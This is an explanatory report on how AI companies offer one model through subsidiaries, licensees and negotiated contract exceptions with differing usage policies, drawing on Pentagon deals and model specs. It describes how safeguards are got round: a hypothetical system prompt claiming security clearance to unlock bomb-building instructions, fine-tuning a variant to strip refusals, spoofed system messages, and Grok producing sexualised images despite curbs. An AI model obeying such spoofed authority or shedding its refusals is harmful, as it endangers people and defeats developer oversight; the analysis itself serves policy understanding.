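# Running one AI model through separate legal entities with different usage policies

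## What it means to run one model under two usage policies

On June 16, 2025, the US Department of Defense, since renamed the Department of War, awarded an agreement worth up to $200 million for prototypes of advanced AI. The department's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists the recipient as OpenAI Public Sector LLC. A different company provides ChatGPT to ordinary users. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024), in force from December 2024, people in the United States who signed up for ChatGPT contracted with OpenAI, L.L.C. Since January 2026, under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), they have contracted with OpenAI OpCo, LLC. The public-sector and consumer companies share a brand but are legally separate, so each can make its own promises to its own customers.

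An AI company can offer one model through several legal entities and let each set different rules about permitted use. A subsidiary is a separate legal entity that a parent company owns or controls. Affiliate is a broader term that covers any entity that controls another, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, so two subsidiaries of one parent are affiliates of each other. A licensee is an independent company that has bought the right to offer the model on its own terms. A developer can also relax its rules for one customer without creating a new entity, by adding a clause called a negotiated exception to that customer's contract. Through any of these arrangements, a soldier may use the same model as a ChatGPT subscriber under rules that are not available to the subscriber.

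The $200 million was a ceiling, and judged by the money committed, the contract was a small pilot. The department committed $1,999,998 at signing. At the end of March 2026, the contract database HigherGov still listed about $2.0 million, with the end date extended by a year to June 2027.

### Rules for customers and behaviour of the model

A model consists of its weights, the numbers set by training, so a copy of the weights is a copy of the model. The weights are the same whichever company sells access to them. A subsidiary can sell access to servers that its parent runs, or it can run a copy in a government data centre, and the model will behave the same way in both places if the rest of the system is the same. Only further training changes the weights, and when a company does this for one class of customer, the result is a model variant. In its announcement of the Pentagon award, OpenAI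 (2025) offered custom models for national security "on a limited basis", so two entities described as selling "one model" may be selling different variants.

A usage policy, or acceptable-use policy, is a list of things that customers may not do with a model. It binds them because they agreed to it in a contract. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. Only seven of the 30 developers explicitly ruled out weapons. The penalty for a breach is also contractual. Under the current ChatGPT terms, OpenAI may suspend or close the account.

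A refusal, by contrast, is something the model does. Developers describe how they want a model to behave in a document called a model spec (Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its own a constitution) and use it in training and testing. Refusal training changes the model's weights so that it declines certain requests. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully match the document, and it treated its usage policies as a separate text about how people should use its products. In a letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) likewise distinguished "policy-level restrictions" on users from "model-level safeguards".

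A company can change a model and its usage policy independently. OpenAI announced its current usage policies on October 21, 2026, and put them into effect on November 20. A policy update like this doesn't require changing the model's weights. A company can also release a retrained model that refuses more or fewer requests than the last one without changing the policy.

A model's trained behavior and its usage policy also cover different things. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the spec as a full account of the company's reasons for having models refuse. Even a perfect list of refusals would not reproduce the usage policy, though. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid academic dishonesty, but a request for an essay on *Hamlet* reads the same whether it comes from a cheat or a theatre critic. Conversely, Klyman points out that many developers train their models to be polite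 without forbidding customers to generate rude text.

A usage policy and a model are only partly independent, because a policy in force during training can affect the model's weights. For GPT-4, released in 2023, OpenAI removed some policy-violating material from the training data and trained the model to refuse certain requests, according to the company's technical report, which Klyman cites. Editing the policy later does not undo such changes to the weights.

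The safeguards outside the weights include classifiers (separate AI systems that look for misuse), identity checks, logging and account bans. A company can set these differently for each customer. In June 2026 Anthropic launched two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on the same underlying model. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic offered Mythos, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted cyberdefenders. It didn't need a subsidiary to do this. Five months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) still described the two products as one model with different safeguards.

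### One request, layer by layer

In its July 2026 principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI named several layers of control that such work may need: contractual restrictions, model behaviour specifications, oversight of the customer, audit logs and misuse classifiers. A hypothetical case helps to distinguish them. A port authority's security office asks a model to list the weak points in its harbour's defences, such as the berths without cameras and the hours when patrol boats change crews. The office wants to close the gaps, but the same list would also help a smuggler or a saboteur.

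The contract applies before anyone sends a request. Under OpenAI's current policies, customers need its review and approval to use the models for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes. Whether a harbour survey counts is a matter of judgement. Fencing around a container yard looks like ordinary building security, while the timetable of armed patrols looks like police work. If OpenAI decides that the work needs approval and withholds it, the port authority has no right to make the request. If the authority buys access through a platform that resells direct use of the models, the platform needs OpenAI's approval as well. The contract does not technically block requests, however, so an office that already has an account and has not read the policy can still send the question.

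An identity check could stop the request at that point by limiting the product to organisations the developer has vetted. Any classifier that scans incoming requests comes next, but it blocks only what its makers built it to detect. At launch, Fable's classifiers covered digital attacks but not patrol boats, so a question about camera coverage would probably have passed. A question about breaking into the harbour's crane-control network would probably have gone to the weaker model.

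The request then reaches the model, which cannot confirm that a port authority sent it unless the developer or the customer supplies that information. Training shapes how the model responds to the wording and context. The model might answer in full, offer general advice on surveying a perimeter, or refuse. Another classifier may then check the answer and block it before it reaches the customer.

The controls after that come too late to stop this answer. Logs let staff find the exchange and act on the account. Anthropic requires all traffic on Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Suspending the account blocks further questions, but the customer keeps the first list. OpenAI also restricts what the port does with the answer. It forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in critical infrastructure without human review, so the port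 authority could ask a permitted question and still break the policy by letting the model's output reroute patrols without that review.

If the same office buys the same model from a public-sector subsidiary whose usage policy expressly permits defence assessments, the contractual obstacle is gone. But if the weights and classifiers are the same ones that commercial customers get, the office may still receive a refusal. To make the permission useful, the company would have to lift a filter, give the model different instructions or train a variant. The reverse case is more awkward for the company. If it tightens the policy and changes nothing else, the model will keep answering a question that customers may no longer ask, and the company can only detect violations and enforce the policy.

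### Ordinary reasons for a separate company

A developer may set up a public-sector subsidiary for reasons largely unrelated to how its model may be used. The Pentagon's notice doesn't include a reason for the choice of entity, so the reasons below apply to government contracting in general and may not be OpenAI's.

Security clearance is the most practical. For classified work, the US government clears a company as well as its staff, examining the legal entity's owners, its senior managers and any foreign influence over it. A subsidiary with a short list of cleared managers is easier to clear than a parent with investors and researchers from many countries, although the government must then also clear the parent or formally exclude it from the classified material. Clearing a company is different from accrediting a product. On its page for government customers, OpenAI lists versions of its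 tools hosted in Amazon's government cloud that meet stricter federal security standards than its government edition of ChatGPT. That difference comes from the hosting, so it would exist whichever company signed the contract.

Procurement rules also favour a separate entity. Government contractors can face special accounting, audit and reporting duties, and a subsidiary keeps those away from the consumer business. The June 2025 award was an "other transaction agreement", a type of contract exempt from most procurement regulation, which Congress created partly to attract firms that do not usually work for the military. HigherGov records significant participation by a non-traditional contractor and lists the award as exempt from the federal cost accounting standards, so the accounting burden was light with or without a subsidiary. A company that expects larger, more conventional awards to follow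 might still want a subsidiary in place.

The standard reason to form a subsidiary is to limit liability. If a contract goes wrong, claimants can normally reach only the assets of the entity that signed it, unless the parent has given a guarantee or a court finds that the separation was a sham. Tax is a weaker reason than people tend to assume, because US federal income tax by default ignores a limited liability company with a single owner. The remaining financial reasons are mostly state tax and tidier accounts.

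None of this requires a second usage policy. When OpenAI announced the award, it stated that all use cases under the contract "must be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies and guidelines". An OpenAI official was more specific in Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, a trade-press report of the same week: those policies "prohibit its use for the development or use of weapons". The Pentagon, for its part, described prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains", while OpenAI's examples were health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence. The descriptions can be reconciled, since much of what an army does in a war involves no weapon. Still, OpenAI's assurance was a public statement about an agreement, and the Pentagon's notice contains no usage terms to set beside it. (A later agreement for classified systems,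 the subject of OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, has terms of its own.)

OpenAI's contracts and policies also divide its rules by kind of use rather than by which subsidiary makes the sale. Three companies may sign the business contract that OpenAI issued in May 2025: OpenAI Public Sector, LLC, a general US company and an Irish one. The same usage policies apply whichever one signs, and government customers get only the rights that other customers get, except where the law requires otherwise. OpenAI later described its October 2025 revision of the policies as a "universal set of policies" across its products. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) extended one set of principles to all of OpenAI's national security and law enforcement work.

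The standard contract still allows exceptions. Where its documents conflict, the signed order form prevails and the usage policies rank last, so an order form could permit what the policies forbid. Later policy changes generally do not apply to order forms that both sides have already signed, so two customers may end up under different versions of the same policy. The Pentagon's agreement was a negotiated prototype deal, and its terms may be stricter or looser than the template's.

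Running a model through a second legal entity allows different usage rules but doesn't require them. Where the rules differ, the model spec, the trained refusals and the outside safeguards may apply to both deployments or only to the first. A safety commitment is a public promise or legal duty about testing, safeguards or forbidden uses, and a parent company may have worded it in a way that does not clearly cover its subsidiaries or licensees. Policy drift is the loosening of rules over time through rewording, added exceptions, reinterpretation or a quiet change of practice. At the extreme, an any-lawful-use clause lets the customer use the model for any purpose the law allows.

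## Subsidiaries, licensees and negotiated exceptions compared

Whether a deal runs through a subsidiary, a licensee or a negotiated exception depends first on who signed it, which press reports do not reliably show. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* credited the June 2025 award to "OpenAI for Government", an initiative rather than a company. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) listed Google LLC and OpenAI Group PBC among the firms that reached agreements in May 2026, but those may be either the real signatories or just the best-known corporate names. Official announcements can be just as imprecise, as when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced a round of awards in July 2025 to "Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, and xAI".

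The U.S. Department of Defense's contract notice of the same day, *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), identifies the recipients more exactly as Anthropic PBC, Google Public Sector LLC and AIQ Phase LLC. OpenAI had received its award a month earlier, so by elimination AIQ Phase signed for xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Neither the notice nor HigherGov's database entry, *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590015*, mentions xAI or explains who owns AIQ Phase.

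The three July agreements have the same $200 million ceiling, and the Pentagon described the work in identical words, although Google signed through a subsidiary and Anthropic signed in its own name. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit, found common terms in all four companies' documents, including promises to share information and to forecast the risks of coming models. At least in the parts that the government released, the choice of signatory made no visible difference to what the companies agreed to do.

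### Google Public Sector and OpenAI Public Sector

Google announced its subsidiary in June 2022. In *Introducing Google Public Sector*, Kurian (2022), the head of Google Cloud, described a company with its own sales, engineering, compliance and security staff and a separate board of directors. Kurian presented the board as a "feedback channel" for learning what government customers need, rather than as a body that decides what they may do. In the announcement's only sentence on permitted use, Kurian wrote that the subsidiary would "operate in accordance with our existing principles". Google therefore tied the subsidiary to its own rules, and if Google loosens them, the subsidiary's customers benefit too.

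Different Google companies hold Google's Pentagon cloud contracts and orders. AFCEA's *Google Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Contract* reports that Google Support Services LLC signed Google's part of the Pentagon's main cloud programme, which has a ceiling of $9 billion. HigherGov's *Delivery Order W519TC25FA214* records that a later order under that programme, for cloud services up to the Secret level, went to Google Public Sector LLC. A reader who knew only that "Google" had a military cloud contract could not tell which company had which obligations to the Pentagon.

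OpenAI's subsidiary has at least two military customers. In October 2025 U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, gave OpenAI Public Sector a one-year, $3.5 million agreement for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*. The contractor codes match those in HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, the record of the June 2025 award, so the same legal entity holds both. Cyber Command filed the purchase under a government code for education and training services, which suggests that "training" means lessons for staff rather than work on a model.

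Cyber Command committed the full $3.5 million at the start, about 75% more than the Pentagon had committed under the much better-known June agreement. Hardly anyone noticed the Cyber Command agreement. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, blames disclosure rules, because agreements of this type do not appear on the government's main public spending site and the database that did list them now requires a login.

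The two agreements also show that one can infer little about the subsidiary as a whole from a promise about one contract. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services. Poulson points out that the Cyber Command agreement was in force at the time. That agreement is compatible with the assurance because Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, although one officer has led both it and the NSA. But the assurance came out of negotiations over a single agreement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said intelligence agencies would need "a follow-on modification" to that contract, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Altman was describing a limit in one contract, which the two sides can amend, rather than a standing policy of OpenAI Public Sector.

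### Microsoft as a licensee

In June 2023 Microsoft began offering OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3 to American government bodies through its Azure OpenAI service. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but did not control it, so this was a licensing arrangement rather than one between affiliates.

Microsoft's *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government* describes how an agency kept its application and data in Azure Government, a cloud that Microsoft runs under stricter security rules. Queries and answers travelled over Microsoft's encrypted network between that cloud and a model that Microsoft hosted in the ordinary commercial cloud.

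Microsoft also controlled the outside safeguards. Customers who met extra eligibility criteria could apply to change the content filters and to switch off the logging of their prompts and the model's answers. Microsoft recommended that government customers complete this process so that no logs of their queries would be stored in the commercial cloud. This was sensible advice for an agency worried about leaks, but without logs Microsoft had no transcripts to check if someone later asked what the agency had used the model for.

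At the time, OpenAI's own usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses, and it continued to do so until January 2024. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarises a WIRED report in which unnamed sources said the Pentagon experimented with Azure OpenAI in 2023, during the ban. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to WIRED that the service became available to the US government that year under Microsoft's terms of service, but did not say when the Pentagon gained access. The spokesperson added that the service was not approved for top-secret work until 2025.

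But other reporting supports part of WIRED's account. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023), published as the service launched, an official at the Defense Technical Information Center confirmed that the centre would experiment with the models. The Intercept (2024) also reported that Microsoft first sold GPT-4 to defence customers in June 2023. So part of the Defense Department publicly planned to use OpenAI's models while OpenAI's policy banned military use. The claim that the Pentagon then tested them depends on anonymous sources. The centre gathers and shares military research, so its experiments may have looked more like library work than warfare, but the policy banned "military" use as well as warfare.

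Nobody has shown that anyone set out to evade the ban, although Gizmodo's word "workaround" suggests it. Unless OpenAI's licence required Microsoft to pass the ban on to its customers, an officer who used GPT-4 on Azure under Microsoft's terms broke no promise to OpenAI, and neither did Microsoft. An ordinary reader of OpenAI's policy in 2023 would still have misunderstood where its models could be used.

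### Anthropic's exceptions and later Pentagon contracts

In 2024, Anthropic loosened its general usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies" by writing exceptions into its service agreements, without using a subsidiary or letting a licensee set the rules. It had already placed two models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, in Amazon's cloud marketplace for the US intelligence agencies and in Amazon's government cloud.

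The exceptions allowed legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomacy to work. All other restrictions stayed in force, including the bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. An analyst at a selected agency could thus ask Claude to look for signs that a foreign army was about to move, but not to help plan a strike on that army.

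The exceptions also covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a level on the scale Anthropic uses to match its safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic would have had to decide again before extending them to a more capable model at a higher level. Microsoft's launch post included no comparable limit on the 2023 exceptions for Azure customers.

Anthropic has since made a related practice routine for other customers. Under its *Usage Policy*, users who do high-risk work in certain fields can apply to programmes such as the Cyber Verification Program, and those who qualify get access with adjusted safeguards. These programmes change the filters around the model, whereas the 2024 exceptions changed what the customer was allowed to do.

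A negotiated exception lasts only while both sides accept it, and the Anthropic-Pentagon dispute of 2026 began when the two could not agree on terms for classified networks. OpenAI did reach terms, and its case combines a subsidiary with a negotiated exception, because the Pentagon amended a contract that OpenAI Public Sector had signed in June 2025. The subsidiary had been in place for months under OpenAI's ordinary usage policies before the Pentagon's demand for new terms put those policies in question. According to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, the Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses" as a condition for offering ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal.

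It is hard to establish what OpenAI finally accepted for classified systems. OpenAI listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no direction of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) argues that the wording still permits anything the government considers legal. The same article describes a contract document that called for a model variant, "OpenAI Mission Models", with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI's spokesperson called the document an early draft and said that the company had rejected the language. A government lawyer confirmed it as the executed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours and later said the document was not the final version. In the updated contract for classified networks, the government blacked out everything under the heading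 about these models. The safest conclusion is that the Pentagon asked for such a variant, but it is unknown whether it got something similar under another description.

### Who can see and stop the use

The table compares the main cases. Its entries on stopping use describe the normal legal position, because none of these companies is known to have cut off a government customer under the relevant terms.

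| | Subsidiary | Licensee | Negotiated exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Google Public Sector, OpenAI Public Sector | Azure OpenAI in 2023 | Anthropic's exceptions of 2024 |
| Who writes the rules | The parent, unless a contract changes them | Microsoft | Anthropic, by agreement with the agency |
| Who signs | The subsidiary | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Who hosts the model | Google's cloud; for OpenAI, the cloud that the contract allows | Microsoft's commercial cloud | Amazon's clouds for government |
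| Who can see its use | The host, as far as the contract permits | Microsoft, unless it has approved switching off logs | Not stated by Anthropic |
| Who can stop it | The subsidiary under its contract; the parent through ownership | Microsoft; OpenAI only through its licence | Anthropic under the contract; Amazon as host |

A developer that signs a contract directly doesn't necessarily know what the customer does with its model. Anthropic was the contracting party and had negotiated its own restrictions. But when Bloomberg News asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, he did not know, The Intercept reported.

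OpenAI may have secured more. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told staff the government would let the company build its own "safety stack", meaning layers of safeguards around the model. The agreement also confines the models to cloud networks, which keeps them off drones and other field equipment and on servers where OpenAI could run such safeguards. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of a February 2026 amendment. The Intercept found no such section in the papers released for Google and xAI, but this is weak evidence of a difference because the outlet was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks.

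Some evidence suggests that Google cannot stop the Pentagon from using its AI in ways it opposes. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that their April 2026 agreement includes terms on changing Google's safety settings and filters at the government's request. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained that the company "can't veto usage", in a post quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google maintains that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. If Turner is right, Google can only hope that the Pentagon will respect this position. Owning the subsidiary doesn't help, because a parent company's control over its subsidiary does not let it cancel rights that a contract has already given the Pentagon.

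### The hard case of Grok

In early January 2026, users were getting Grok to produce images that undressed women and children, and the resulting limits depended on where people used it. On January 9, people needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images with Grok on the social network X. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that they could still generate images without one in the standalone Grok app. Days later, X announced further curbs that, according to Reuters, blocked Grok from generating sexualised images in public posts on X, with more restrictions in unspecified places where such content is illegal.

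So one product had two sets of limits, but it is much less clear that there were two companies with two policies. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) calls X the parent company of Grok's operator. The encyclopedia article *XAI (company)* instead describes X and xAI as combined under a holding company, X.AI Holdings Corp., which would make them sister companies if each kept its own legal existence. The app's current *Terms of Service* (SpaceXSI, 2026) name SpaceXAI LLC as the user's contracting party and attach an acceptable use policy, but they don't settle the point because they date from October, eight months after the rocket company SpaceX bought xAI.

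The limits were a paywall and a filter rather than usage policies, and one company running two apps could have set them just as easily. Grok is closer to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos than to a subsidiary with its own usage policy, except that xAI left the looser version open to anyone who downloaded the app.

The stricter limits also did not reliably change what Grok produced. Nine reporters tested it after X's announcement, and Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that it still generated sexualized images, even when they warned that the subjects did not consent. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. Comparing only the announced limits would have made X look considerably safer than it was.

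### What a subsidiary adds to a contract clause

Creating a subsidiary does little to help a company change what customers may do. When Google launched its public-sector subsidiary, the announcement stressed security certification, but by its own account Google Cloud already had more than 100 products with federal security authorisation that day. Forrester's *Google Public Sector Is A Move To Amplify Industry-Specific Credentials* noted in 2022 that neither Amazon nor Microsoft had set up a separate subsidiary for public-sector work, and both were already large suppliers of government cloud services. Anthropic's 2025 award shows that an AI developer can also sign a Pentagon agreement directly.

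A subsidiary could adopt a single looser policy for all its customers, publish it and keep it in force after individual contracts end. A negotiated clause covers only the customer who signed it and ends with the contract, so a developer that wants looser rules for a hundred agencies has to negotiate or at least copy the clause a hundred times. A subsidiary's policy would save that effort and let outsiders read the rules, which they mostly cannot do with negotiated terms.

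Neither Google nor OpenAI is known to have a subsidiary with a published usage policy looser than the parent's. None appears in the Pentagon's award notices, Google's founding announcement or OpenAI's standard business contract. SpaceXAI LLC has its own policy, but it makes the model itself, so the policy isn't a looser version of another developer's. The known military exceptions reached customers through Microsoft's licence or through negotiated terms. A subsidiary may have looser rules that it does not publish, and the Pentagon's papers are redacted heavily enough to hide them.

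## Which deployments a model spec covers

A public-sector subsidiary sells a model that its parent has already trained, whatever usage rules the subsidiary adopts. The parent's model spec may therefore shape the subsidiary's service even if no contract mentions the spec. This depends on how the parent built the spec into the model and which models it wrote the spec for.

### How a written spec gets into a model

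A published spec affects a model's behaviour only if its text shapes the training or appears in the conversation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation" and names people, rather than the model, as its main audience.

A developer can use a model spec to produce training examples. In one example from OpenAI's spec, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer provides a plan, while the disapproved one starts with the ethics of selling tobacco. Staff or another model can write many more such pairs from the underlying rule, which is to assume good intentions. Training on them adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the approved ones more likely.

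Developers can also use the spec to grade a model's answers during training. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, a model receives a request with the relevant written policy and reasons about how the policy applies before it answers. A second model, which has the same policy, scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones. It then trains the first model on those requests, reasoning and answers without the policy text, so that the model learns to apply the policy from memory. In a further round, the model generates new answers, a grader that can read the policy scores them, and training reinforces the ones that score well.

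Developers also test finished models against their specs. OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as much of its spec as possible, and found that GPT-5 and later models follow the spec more consistently than earlier ones. OpenAI attributes a small part of the gain to judging older models by newer rules. Tests like these don't change a model's weights, and a good score applies only to the model tested, so a variant for government customers would need its own test.

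Lastly, the developer can state a rule at run time, in text that it inserts before the user's conversation. OpenAI calls the text it inserts "system messages", and its spec allows these messages to vary some rules by product or by the user's age. Such a rule takes effect immediately and lasts only as long as someone keeps inserting it.

When several companies serve the same model, which deployments follow a rule depends largely on how the rule is applied. If a parent trains a rule into the weights and two subsidiaries run copies, both copies have the rule, even if nobody at either subsidiary has read the spec. If the parent instead puts the rule in a system message for its consumer app, a subsidiary that builds a separate service has to insert the same message, or its customers will get the model without the rule. If one subsidiary trains its copy further, the other's copy doesn't change.

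A shared product name is weak evidence that two deployments behave the same way. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT on October 29, 2026 to give shorter and less flattering answers, but only for people who were signed out or on its Free and Go plans. The main GPT-6 model did not change for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI's spec discourages flattery for all these users, so people covered by the same spec got different behaviour depending on what they paid.

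Customers can also end up with models from different periods. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 Terra from two of its ChatGPT tools on December 23, 2026, but customers whose requests are processed in the United Arab Emirates will keep it for now. The model predates the current spec, which OpenAI published on October 29. OpenAI tries to write the spec for behaviour up to three months ahead of its present models and acknowledges that training may lag behind updates. A deployment that stays on old weights may therefore never match the published spec.

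### What the scope clauses include

Anthropic wrote its January 2026 constitution for its mainline, general-access Claude models, and acknowledges in it that some models it trained for specialised uses do not fully fit the document. A reader cannot tell from this whether a model for a defence agency counts as mainline.

Read literally, the constitution's scope clause covers Claude Fable 5, which is on general release. Whether it covers the restricted Claude Mythos 5 is unclear, even though Anthropic has described that product publicly. Both products run on the same weights, so Anthropic's training on the constitution presumably shapes both. Training can therefore extend a spec's influence to deployments that its scope clause doesn't cover.

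In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that the document covers "the models that power OpenAI's products", including the platform on which other companies build. That sentence has no exemption for specialised models. It also doesn't mention government or internal models, so readers have to infer whether those are covered. On any ordinary reading, a government edition of ChatGPT is an OpenAI product, and so is GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a life-sciences model that OpenAI offers only to organisations it has approved. A model that OpenAI's staff use only for their own research powers no product, so it seems to fall outside the spec.

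A second clause reaches further. OpenAI committed itself to a set of red lines "across all deployments of our models", which on its face includes government and internal use. The red lines rule out using the models to facilitate war crimes, persecution, mass surveillance or the creation of cyber, biological or nuclear weapons, among other harms. (The mention of cyber weapons sits awkwardly with a sale to U.S. Cyber Command, though that agreement appears to buy lessons for staff.)

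But the red lines are promises by OpenAI, which describes them as principles that guide its approach to model behaviour and policy. They appear in an overview that OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers, before the part that instructs the model. Although the red lines have the widest scope of the commitments, they affect a given model only to the extent that OpenAI turns them into rules and trains the model on those rules.

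OpenAI made some further promises only for products that it sells directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. These include being open about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, and disclosing more when it significantly adapts that behaviour through system messages or because of local law. OpenAI encourages, but does not require, companies that build on its models and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT accounts to follow the same principles. A civil servant therefore has a weaker assurance when using ChatGPT through a department's account than when using a personal one.

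These readings rest on the 2025 text, but most of them should still hold. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 edition with an earlier one and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. OpenAI had also revised the spec in August 2026, but its release note, as Releasebot reproduces it, mentions no change to either. OpenAI's announcement of the new edition, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says the spec describes "how we want our models to behave", without limiting this to particular customers.

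Microsoft's draft code of conduct applies to the company's in-house AI, so coverage depends on who made the model, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models, which are not in-house in the usual sense. An agency could therefore buy two models from Microsoft under one contract, one covered by Microsoft's code and the other by OpenAI's spec.

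### What a deployer can change

OpenAI wrote much of its model spec as defaults, so the spec does not fix everything that a model covered by it does. The spec gives every rule and instruction a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority.

Root rules have the highest authority. They come only from the spec and the detailed policies it contains, and no message can override them. Most are prohibitions, for example on contributing to catastrophes or to direct physical harm. Next are system rules, which only OpenAI can set or change, and which it can change through system messages. Below these are instructions from developers, OpenAI's term for customers who build applications on its models, and then instructions from users. The spec also contains defaults that a developer or user can switch off. Some, such as objectivity, can be switched off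 only by an explicit instruction. Others, called guidelines, can also be switched off implicitly. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

OpenAI has kept this arrangement in the current edition of its Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

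A rule can change level between editions, however, which matters as much to a deployer as a change in wording. In October 2026 OpenAI moved its rule on controlling and communicating side effects, such as files that a model deletes while doing something else, from root level to user level. Any deployer can now switch the rule off with an explicit instruction in a prompt, which nobody could do before. Mowshowitz regretted the move, but passed on an AI model's assessment that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

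### A subsidiary that teaches bomb disposal

In a hypothetical case, a public-sector subsidiary of OpenAI serves the ordinary commercial model to an army school for bomb-disposal technicians. The instructors want realistic practice devices, which the subsidiary's usage policy allows. In the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of each conversation), the subsidiary tells the model that all students have security clearance and that it may explain in full how to build homemade bombs.

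OpenAI cites a request for help making a bomb as an example of what its hard safety rules should decide. Hard rules can have root or system authority. We first assume that the rule against such help is a root rule, like others against physical harm.

The model has to determine how much authority the subsidiary's prompt has. People often call a customer's standing instructions a system prompt, but in OpenAI's scheme they are only a developer message. If the subsidiary counts as a customer, a root rule overrides the permission in its prompt. If it counts as part of OpenAI, its prompt might qualify as a real system message, but root rules override those too. The statement about clearances doesn't change this, because the model should not let lower-level text influence how it interprets a higher rule. The model should ignore the permission and follow the rest of the prompt, so it can still teach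 the students how to recognise a device and how far back to move a crowd, but not how to build one.

If the rule has only system authority, the subsidiary can lift it for the school only if it may act for OpenAI and is not just a customer. The spec treats OpenAI as a single actor, although several legal entities trade under the name. The subsidiary's corporate status matters only at this middle level, because nobody can unlock a root rule by prompt and any customer can change the defaults lower down.

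The model cannot check whether a message really comes from the system, the developer or the user, because software outside the model applies those labels. A subsidiary or licensee that runs its own copy on its own servers could label its text a system message, even without OpenAI's authorisation. The main protection for system-level rules is therefore the parent's control over who may write system messages.

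The model may not always follow the spec. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models depart from it, including that training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and cannot cover every situation. A model that should refuse might well give a few building instructions in response to an official-sounding prompt about cleared army technicians, and only tests of actual refusal rates can show how often this happens.

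The case changes if the subsidiary, with the parent's permission, takes a copy of the weights and trains its own variant on thousands of questions from bomb-disposal courses, with full answers, until the model reliably explains how to build the devices. The order of authority no longer prevents those explanations. It settles conflicts between instructions that a model receives, and it works only because OpenAI trained the model to follow it. The subsidiary has now partly undone that training. It may also have removed refusals it wanted to keep, because training often generalises in ways the trainer did not intend. For example, the variant could also answer more questions about poisons.

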